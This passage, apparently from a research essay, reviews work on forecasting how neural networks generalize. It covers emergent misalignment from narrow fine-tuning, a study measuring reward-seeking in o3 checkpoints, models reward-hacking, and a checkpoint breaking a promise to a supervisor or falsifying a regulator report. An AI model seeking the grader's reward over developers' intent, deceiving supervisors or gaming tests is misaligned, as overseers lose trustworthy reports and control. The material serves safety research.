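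Some studies predict misalignment without explaining it. Zhang and colleagues measured a model's activations on each question before fine-tuning and used them to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. The activations accounted for 20–50% of the variation in alignment between questions. But the researchers had to fit their formula to scores from models they had already fine-tuned.

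Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a surprisingly regular relationship between misbehavior in the training subject and in other subjects. If p is the rate of unsafe answers in the training subject and q is the rate in another subject, then

Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ α + βΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, with α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, raising p from 50% to 84% would raise q from 31% to 54%. For each pair of subjects, five models of different designs fell close to the same line. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, it typically explained 67% of the variation in unsafe answers and 94% of the variation in excessive flattery.

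Common ways of restraining training, such as penalizing large parameters, moved models along the line but barely changed its slope, which means they reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less. For reasons Mukherjee and colleagues don't know, training only the last three layers did lower the slope for unsafe answers, so the model could learn the bad behavior in one subject with less effect on others.

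Nadaf tried to forecast changes from the first training step. For each test question, Nadaf calculated how much that step would favor a harmful answer over a harmless one. These values correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how the model's preferences later changed, but most of that correlation came from some questions being easier to shift than others under any fine-tuning. A first step on ordinary chat data favored the harmful answers even more than a first step on insecure code did. The measure also ranked insecure code as slightly worse than the same code presented as being for a class, but in this model the classroom version led to more misaligned answers after training.

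The table separates what researchers could have measured before any fine-tuning from what they had to learn from fine-tuned models.

| Result | Available beforehand | Needed from fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: closer questions get more harmful answers | Distance of each question from the training data | Which layer to use |
| Nadaf: removing a subspace prevents misalignment | The subspace | Nothing |
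| Nadaf: the first step indicates later changes | The first step's effect on each question | How to convert that effect into a later change |
| Zhang and colleagues: activations predict alignment | Activations on each question | The fitted formula |
| Wang and colleagues: one component marks misaligned models | The list of components | Which component to watch |
| Mukherjee and colleagues: rates in two subjects follow a line | Nothing | The line and the new model's rate in the training subject |

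Nadaf's removal experiment needed nothing from a fine-tuned model, but it predicts the effect of an intervention, not how a model will behave without that intervention. The distance measure comes closest to predicting ordinary behavior, but it only ranks questions by how harmful the answers will be. It doesn't predict how often the model will misbehave or in what way. Researchers developed both methods after the discovery of emergent misalignment, when they already knew to look for harmful answers.

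The distance measure resembles the kernel formula for fine-tuning, but Li and colleagues did not derive it from that formula, and it ignores the training errors, which the formula includes. Secure and insecure answers to the same coding requests give exactly the same distances, although only the insecure ones cause misalignment. When Li and colleagues added a few random characters to the end of a question, the harmfulness of the answers could change considerably, and distance failed to predict the effect. A direction that they fitted to the fine-tuned models' scores did better.

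Another explanation resembles simplicity bias. Zhang and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues, who found that general misalignment is a more efficient and stable solution than misbehaving only in the training subject. Zhang and colleagues tried several learning-rate schedules, but none led to a less harmful solution that fitted the data equally well. This fits the idea that training favors the general solution. But Soligo and colleagues compared two solutions they already knew about, much as Wang and Murfet did with their two rules for brackets.

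Singular learning theory might suggest looking for directions in which the model can change without affecting its loss. Nadaf looked for one among the weight changes associated with the persona and found none. The loss curved upward in every one of these directions, with about seven times as much total curvature as in a random comparison. Nadaf didn't compare the general solution with a narrow one, so general misalignment could still have a lower local learning coefficient.

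*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the cause of emergent misalignment as one that "remains contested". The proposed explanations make different predictions, but researchers have tested each one with different models, data and training methods. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark that measures eight kinds of misbehavior separately and applied it to eight models and 13 training sets. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways, so a theory that predicted the rate correctly might not predict how a model would misbehave.

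At the start of 2025, Betley and colleagues could have concluded from generalization theory that their data did not determine the model's behavior elsewhere. A kernel calculation might have indicated which questions the training would affect most. Predicting that the model would praise Nazis would also have required knowing what it had learned to associate with people who sabotage code, which depends on its pretraining data.

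## Can a theory of reinforcement learning dynamics predict whether models come to seek reward?

Emergent misalignment usually starts with training data that contains bad behavior. But a language model might also learn a wrong goal from reinforcement learning in which every reward is correct. It could learn to do whatever it believes the grader (the process that scores its work) rewards.

### A proxy that more mazes can't expose

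Suppose a mouse has learned to go wherever it expects reward. If reaching the cheese earns the reward, the mouse goes to the cheese in every maze. Its regret is then always zero, so an adversary that searches for mazes with high regret won't find any. In training, this goal and the intended one lead to different behavior only when the grader makes a mistake, and then the reward-seeking mouse scores higher than a mouse with the intended goal.

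*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The CoinRun agent doesn't qualify, because it could earn reward by running to the right without representing reward. A model that cheats on coding tests doesn't necessarily qualify either, since it may have learned only one trick, such as skipping the difficult tests. The definition does cover a model that pleases graders to protect some other goal, as Carlsmith's schemers would.

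A reward-seeker may do well on any safety test that it thinks someone is grading. When there is no grader, its goal no longer determines what it does, so we could correctly predict that a model will seek reward and still not know how it will behave in those situations.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two goals by changing what a model believed. They used a language model to write thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, OpenAI's grader gave higher scores to Python code in a certain style, while users preferred the opposite style. The other set reversed these preferences. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set and compared the code the copies wrote. The documents described only the grader's scoring and the users' preferences, not how AI models behaved, so the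 copies couldn't simply imitate behavior they had read about. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been easier, but models sometimes recognize such a prompt as a test.

Let R(G_f, D_¬f) be how often a copy uses style f after learning that the grader G wants f and the other party D wants the opposite. The measure of reward-seeking is

Δ = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f),

where logit R is ln(R / (1 − R)). If a model uses f 80% of the time when the grader wants it and 40% of the time when only the users do, Δ is 1.39 + 0.41 = 1.8. A model that follows the users would have a negative Δ.

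The documents have to describe two parties with opposing preferences because models infer one party's wishes from another's. Early trials used documents about a single party. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European Union law favored a style, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style.

To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure always identified the party that version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks it worked for two of the versions, but the one trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's training, partly because gpt-oss-120b favored the grader to begin with. That is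 plausible, but it means the sign of Δ is less reliable than a change in Δ.

### Four checkpoints of o3

They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three coding styles and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

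Averaged over all the tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, whichever party opposed it. The gap changed comparatively little in the pairings without the grader, so the change wasn't just a stronger response to whatever was in the documents. The rise was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks, and smaller and less certain in the other two.

Another experiment made the model choose between honesty and finishing its task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then needed that tool to complete its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred.

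| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task completed | Grader wants honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had learned anything from the documents, so documents saying that the grader wanted completion changed little. Those saying that the grader wanted honesty nearly stopped the lying. The same pattern appeared when the model had to decide whether to falsify a report to regulators.

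Models that had learned to reward-hack were also more sensitive to the grader. On one coding style, the average difference in favor of the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the difference rose from 2 points to 15.

Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations for the trend in o3, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better or reasoning for longer, and found none adequate. They couldn't rule out that some unnoticed difference between the documents favored one party. All four checkpoints also come from a single run, so they are weak evidence of how often reinforcement learning has this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement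 learning, and did not find the effect. A theory would have to explain why one run made a model seek reward and another apparently didn't.

### How a trait spreads

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organizations, addresses this question. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models.

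Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an equation for how traits spread from a few definitions. A trait is anything we can score in a pair of a prompt x and an answer a, such as whether the answer flatters the user. Call the score s(x, a), and call its average over the model's answers the trait level T. A training step multiplies the probability of each pair by some factor ω(x, a). Probabilities add up to 1 before and after the step, so the average of ω is 1. The new trait level is the average of ωs, and the change is

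ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] = Cov(ω, s).

A trait spreads if training tends to make the answers that have it more likely, whether or not the trait helped to earn the reward. This describes the first term of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. A second term covers cases where the same answer comes to show the trait more or less strongly during training, as can happen when the trait is a pattern in the network's activations. The derivation assumes that a training step never produces an answer that previously had zero probability.

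For example, suppose a model reasons about its grader in 10% of its answers, and 80% of those answers are right, compared with 60% of the others. If a training step makes every right answer 5% more likely and every wrong one about 8% less likely, the share of answers with this reasoning rises from 10% to 10.24%. If training only moved probability from wrong answers to right ones in this way, the share would stop rising at 12.9%, which is the share of right answers that had this reasoning at the start. For the reasoning to spread to most answers, training would have to strengthen the habit of thinking about graders, including on prompts where it makes no difference to the answer.

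Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. They gave some answers a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on reward. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. A trait that no answer displayed couldn't spread.

They also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint from the user, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the experiment. Only correct answers earned reward. The equation closely matched the measured changes in how much a wrong hint swayed the model.

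The match is less impressive as a prediction than it looks. The equation follows from the definitions and holds for any training step, so a close match mainly confirms that the researchers sampled enough answers. They found ω by comparing the model before and after the step. The equation can therefore show that a trait spread because it accompanied successful answers, but a forecast would require another way to find ω.

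### What variety favors

The essay *Physics of RL* puts forward the hypothesis that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A simple model shows why that might happen. In the mixture model of Barzdukas and colleagues, reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of fixed policies, and of two policies that earn the maximum reward r\*, the one with the larger weight pulls ahead. Suppose now that we divide the same amount of training equally among K environments. Each environment has its own narrow trick with weight w_n, and a general strategy with weight w_g works in all of them. Every environment strengthens the general strategy, but only one strengthens each trick. The logarithm of w_g / w_n then changes at the rate

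(w_g − w_n / K)(r\* − r̄),

where r̄ is the average reward. With one environment, this is the earlier formula. If each trick starts with a weight of 20% and the general strategy with 2%, the trick pulls ahead in a single environment. With more than ten environments, the general strategy gains on the tricks instead. If it starts at 0.2%, it needs more than a hundred.

So a strategy that is ten times rarer at the start needs ten times as many environments, which gives a straight line on a log-log plot. *Physics of RL* reports a boundary of roughly this shape in its own toy model of reward-seeking.

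The formula assumes that reasoning about the grader is a single strategy, so that practicing it in one environment strengthens it in the others. According to a comment on *Physics of RL*, the argument depends on this. If a network learned to think about graders separately for coding and for conversation, each habit would be another narrow trick. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to depend somewhat on context, and they limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The formula also assumes that the general strategy works as well as the tricks from the start. The same comment suggests that this may not be necessary, because a model that thinks explicitly about reward may improve faster.

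A more serious problem is that "do what the developers intend" also works in every environment. Variety strengthens both this motive and reward-seeking equally, so the argument explains why either might beat a collection of tricks, but not which will win. If both always earn full reward, the earlier formula applies again, and the one that starts with more weight increases its lead. Other motives may be just as general. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take several related motives about as seriously, and that these pose different risks.

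Grading mistakes break the tie between the intended goal and reward-seeking. Suppose that in 1% of tasks the grader rewards something the developers didn't want. Once training has removed the strategies that fail, reward-seeking earns more than the average reward and the intended goal earns less, so every further step moves weight from the intended goal to reward-seeking. The shift is slow if reward-seeking is rare, but it doesn't stop while the mistakes continue. More varied training could speed up the shift if that training is harder to grade accurately.

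The o3 results fit this account, but they don't test the hypothesis about variety. The checkpoints came from different points in one run, so the later ones had more training. Isolating the effect of variety would require comparing runs that used the same amount of compute on different numbers of environments.

### Where the traits come from

Simplicity bias and the free-energy account of reinforcement learning both compare solutions by properties such as their complexity and reward. A theory of dynamics instead follows the behaviors that training reinforces along the way. Two goals can earn the same reward at the end of training but differ in how likely training is to produce them, because one led to more successes early on, when the model still failed often. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the starting mix of behaviors, which the theory takes as given.

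Earlier training supplies most of the behaviors that reinforcement learning strengthens. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning after pretraining as amplifying behaviors the model already has. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies how a model's starting point affects the outcome, including "rich-get-richer" dynamics like those in the formula above. Because a behavior the model never tries can't be rewarded, *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that developers should influence which motives a model tries out during training, as well as which ones they reward.

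Researchers can sample a language model's starting mix before reinforcement learning begins, which they can't usefully do for a mouse with random parameters. But reading a model's reasoning may not be enough to count its reward-seeking answers. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, an early and a late o3 checkpoint both mentioned their graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, although they responded very differently to the fictional documents. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report in which a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

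A forecast also needs ω, the factor by which a training step changes the probability of each answer, including answers to prompts that the step didn't use. Kernel theory offers a way to estimate ω in advance. If f is the logarithm of an answer's probability, a small step changes f by ln ω, and the kernel formula for fine-tuning approximates that change as a sum over the training examples, weighted by similarity. Whether training a model to please one grader makes it more likely to please another would then depend on how similar the two situations are under the network's kernel.

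## What would a theory have to predict to settle the question?

No theory so far can predict which goal a large model will learn. To settle the question, a theory would have to predict how the network behaves in situations where the candidate goals conflict, using only what developers know before training: the architecture, the starting parameters, the data or environment, the reward and the optimizer.

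### A forecast for the mouse

The table shows an example of such a forecast, with made-up numbers, for a mouse that trains in mazes where the cheese is always in the corner. A disambiguating maze has the cheese somewhere else.

| What the theory states | Forecast for the mouse |
|---|---|
| Probability of each off-distribution behavior | 90% of training runs produce a mouse that goes to the corner, 6% one that goes to the cheese only when it is close, 1% one that goes to the cheese, and 3% one that does something else |
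| Share of disambiguating data at which the choice flips | Half of the runs produce a cheese-seeker once 4% of the training mazes are disambiguating |
| Spread across seeds | At 4%, nearly every run produces a clear corner-seeker or a clear cheese-seeker, with fewer than one in ten in between |
| Effect of scale and pretraining | Doubling the network's width lowers the 4% to 3%, and starting from a network that already recognizes food lowers it to 0.2% |

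Developers need the probabilities because they can't retrain their largest models to see what else might have happened. The list of behaviors also has to allow for ones that nobody expects. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers on a version of the bracket task, where counting brackets and checking their nesting both fit the training data. On sequences where the two rules disagree, 18 of the networks followed neither and answered yes whenever the first bracket was an opening one. That rule gets half of the negative training examples wrong, so the networks can't have relied on it on the training data. A theory that divided all the probability between the two fitting rules would have assigned this outcome zero probability.

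Designers can use the flip point to decide how many disambiguating mazes to add, but it may also depend on the rest of the data. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions. To turn "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?", a model can move either the first auxiliary verb or the one in the main clause. The two rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", but the training questions included no such sentences. The models also had to copy some statements unchanged, which requires neither rule. All 50 runs failed to learn the main-clause rule when none of the copied statements had a clause between the subject and its verb. The models strongly favored that rule when all of the copied statements had such a clause. Copying never penalized the wrong rule, so a theory that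 counted only examples contradicting that rule would not have predicted this effect.

When Qin and colleagues mixed the two kinds of statement, some runs settled entirely on one rule and some on the other. The rest kept switching between them during training, although their accuracy on ordinary test questions stayed perfect. An average of 50% might therefore not describe any actual network, so a theory has to predict the spread across seeds. For the runs that kept switching, it would also have to account for when training stops.

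Scale matters because researchers would test a theory on small networks and then want to apply it to large ones. In Li and colleagues' experiment, one-layer networks never learned to check nesting, and two-layer networks leaned towards it more than three-layer ones did. Someone who extended the trend from one layer to two would have wrongly predicted that three-layer networks would lean towards it even more. Weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, made two-layer networks more likely to check nesting but three-layer networks more likely to count.

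Precise forecasts are possible in simple systems, but nobody has made a comparable one for an agent's goal. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) taught networks a set of facts that left a rule ambiguous, then added a single fact that resolved the ambiguity. After 2,000 more passes through the data, the networks got 77% to 100% of the withheld cases right, compared with 3% to 11% for networks without the extra fact. The paper also predicted how long each network would take to reach 90%, and at least 99.5% of these predictions were correct to within one measurement interval.

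### Reading the rule from a trained network

A network's behavior is easier to predict after training, when researchers can look inside it. Li and colleagues examined their networks' attention heads, the components of a transformer that set how much weight each part of the input gets. At the end of a sequence, some heads consistently separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from those where they didn't. A network that only compares totals doesn't need this information, so the researchers guessed that networks with such heads would check nesting.

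They looked for the heads using only sequences like those in training, on which both rules give the same answer. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the nesting rule on most of the sequences where the rules disagree. The method missed about a third of the networks that followed the rule. A similar sign worked for 79 of the question-forming models. Of the models it flagged, 76% followed the main-clause rule, and it missed 15% of the models that followed that rule.

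Li and colleagues then made every head spread its attention evenly, to test whether the pattern caused the behavior. Networks with one type of head became less likely to follow the nesting rule, as expected. But networks with the more common type became more likely to follow it, so these heads had been suppressing the behavior that their presence predicted. In the question-forming models, removing the pattern made almost no difference. A pattern inside a network can therefore reliably predict the network's behavior without causing it.

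In one comparison, a plain statistical summary of only a network's depth, width and weight decay did even better than the heads. Using the summary, Li and colleagues could rank a random nesting network above a random other network 95% of the time, compared with 85% using the heads. But when they held out all the networks with a particular depth and weight decay, the rate fell to 54% using the summary, barely better than guessing, and to 73% using the heads.

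Designers could get a warning from this kind of evidence before releasing the mouse, even if they hadn't thought of moving the cheese. They would still need to know what a corner-seeking network looks like inside, and Li and colleagues checked their signs on hundreds of networks whose behavior they could observe. Designers would also have to train the mouse before they could get the warning.

### Steering and explaining

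Designers can sometimes change what a network learns without being able to forecast it. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025) presents a method that removes chosen concepts from a language model's internal representation during fine-tuning. Researchers used it to train models to write insecure code without making them broadly misaligned and without changing the training data. But they already knew that training on insecure code causes misalignment, and a developer without a forecast may not know that there is anything to remove.

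Adding disambiguating data is a blunter way to steer how a model generalizes. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) reports that models trained on the ambiguous questions contained a smaller network for each rule, which researchers could isolate by removing the other parts. When the training data also included examples that fit only the main-clause rule, the researchers could no longer find a network that followed the first-verb rule, and vice versa. Because this worked in either direction, they needed to know that there were two rules but not which one the models would otherwise prefer.

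A theory achieves least when it only explains a result afterwards, because researchers can choose an explanation that fits, as with the yellow gem. The explanation becomes useful when it predicts the result of the next test.

### A fair test

Even a method designed to make forecasts can rely on knowing the outcome. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to predict the effect of fine-tuning without carrying it out. They average a model's activations over the training examples, then add a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answers questions. Fine-tuning on one innocuous-looking dataset raised the rate at which a Qwen model named the panda as its favorite animal from 13.4% to 30.0%, and the method predicted 25.8%. But the researchers tried multiples from 0 to 8 and took the best result as the prediction, and someone forecasting a new model's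 behavior wouldn't know which multiple was best.

The same method predicted that a preference for Ronald Reagan would reach 22%, but it reached 98.4%. For New York City, the method predicted a rise from 75.8% to 83.0%, but the figure fell to 3.4%. The baselines, a keyword search and an AI judge, predicted 0% for everything, so beating them shows little. Predicting no change would have been a stronger baseline, and for New York City it would have been more accurate than the new method.

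In a fair test, theorists would publish their forecasts, with no adjustable numbers left, before anyone trains the networks. A separate team would choose the goal conflicts, including some unlike any used to develop the theory. That team would also collect guesses from experienced researchers and forecasts from simple rules, such as "the mouse does what it did in the most similar training maze", for comparison.

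Suppose the theory gives a 95% probability that a mouse will seek the corner, the experts say 80%, and 93 out of 100 training runs produce corner-seekers. The odds in favor of the theory over the experts are then

(0.95/0.80)⁹³ × (0.05/0.20)⁷ ≈ 530 to 1.

After a single training run that produced a model that seeks the corner, the odds would be only 1.19 to 1, so one outcome is almost no evidence about a theory of this kind. For models too expensive to retrain, researchers would have to combine forecasts about many models and behaviors.

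Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) have built much of such a test for language models in *Alignment Forecasting*. Their benchmark has over 5,000 questions, each asking whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will noticeably increase a given failure, such as deception or flattery. They developed their forecasting method on weaker models, then tested it on five stronger ones with new datasets. Given a random case where the failure increased and a random case where it didn't, the method ranked the first higher 80% of the time. The best of the leading AI models reached 65% when simply asked for a forecast. On the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, the method scored 0.134. Always predicting the overall frequency of increases, about 22%, would score about 0.17.

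The method uses four numbers: how coherently the data encourage the failure, how broadly they encourage bad behavior in general, how often the failure appeared in earlier experiments, and how often the model already showed it. An AI model provides the first two by reading the data. None of the four comes from a theory of generalization, so a theory would have to beat this method, not just chance. The benchmark is limited to failures measured with multiple-choice questions after supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples.

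Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tested some theories more directly in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They trained three models to show one of 24 traits at a time and measured how the other traits changed. Before seeing any results, Claude Opus 5.5 made forecasts based on one theory at a time, such as simplicity bias. The table shows how well various forecasts matched the effects of supervised fine-tuning.

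| Forecast | Rank correlation with the results |
|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning from a named theory | 0.21 to 0.35 |
| Claude, with no theory | About 0.35 |
| The model's forecast of its own changes | 0.24 |
| The same model, told in a prompt to show the trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of training the model on other traits | 0.58 |
| The effect of the same training on other models | 0.71 |

No theory clearly improved the forecasts. This is only weak evidence against the theories, because Claude applied short verbal summaries of them and did not calculate anything. The two best forecasts had an unfair advantage because they used results from other fine-tuned models, but a theory still has to improve on them. Some of the results would have made good test cases. For example, training a model to be cooperative made it more willing to help with harmful requests and less caring towards the user,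 the opposite of what human psychology would suggest.

### Does alignment need such a theory?

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that it does. Most current methods for giving a model the right goals work by changing its training data, so developers control the goals only through a process they don't understand. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025), one of Pepin Lehalleur's coauthors, compares this to the early steam engine, which engineers improved by trial and error until its boilers began to explode. After an explosion in Norwich killed ten people in 1817, a parliamentary committee recommended stronger iron, safety valves and pressure tests, decades before thermodynamics was developed. Hoogland concludes that pushing a technology into extreme conditions eventually requires theory.

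The best reply is that none of the committee's three recommendations needed thermodynamics, and AI developers could likewise rely on tests, monitoring and training methods that don't depend on knowing a network's bias. But the engineers could test a boiler above its working pressure because they knew that pressure made boilers burst, while developers often don't know which change in circumstances will reveal a wrong goal.

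*Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization* (Tan, 2025) proposes an empirical science of "generalization propensities", meaning which policies language models tend to learn when several achieve a similar loss. Researchers would pair many narrow training tasks with tests for broader traits, and use the results to profile how models generalize. They would also test ways of changing those tendencies, separately and in combination. Filtering harmful material out of the data, for example, might work by itself but make a model harder to align later.

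Chen and colleagues' results support this approach, because their method worked on stronger models and new data without deep theory. The main objection is that a catalog of past results may fail just when conditions change, as Li and colleagues' summary of depth and weight decay did. In Hunter and colleagues' experiments, the effects of supervised fine-tuning correlated at only 0.42 with the effects of reinforcement learning for the same trait. A developer who switched training methods would need new experiments or a theory that covers both methods.

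Some researchers who favor the empirical approach also doubt that inductive bias is the right concept. It usually describes low-level preferences, such as one for smooth functions, and scheming seems far removed from those. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) concede much of this in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They expect the theory to be "too low-level to answer important questions of semantic meaning on its own" and want it to work alongside interpretability research, which would identify the meaningful parts of a network. The theory wouldn't need a definition of scheming. If researchers could identify the features in a model that track its grader or its users, theorists could try to predict how strongly the model's actions will depend on each after training.

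Others think the whole project is intractable and would put the effort into safeguards and policy. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept that the understanding safety requires may be unattainable. Simon and colleagues offer the strongest reply. They argue that researchers know the update rule and can record every parameter at every step, so nothing about training is hidden. The difficulty is complexity, but physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. Theory already helps developers choose a learning rate (the size of the training steps) on a small network and reuse it on a much larger one.

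A theory of averages might predict which goal most runs will learn, but it would be less suited to finding the one run in 500 that learns something strange. The mouse and most other experiments on goal misgeneralization are also small or handcrafted, and Simon and colleagues expect their theory to break down in many such cases. The theory could fail on the mouse and still be right about large models, where it would be much harder to check.
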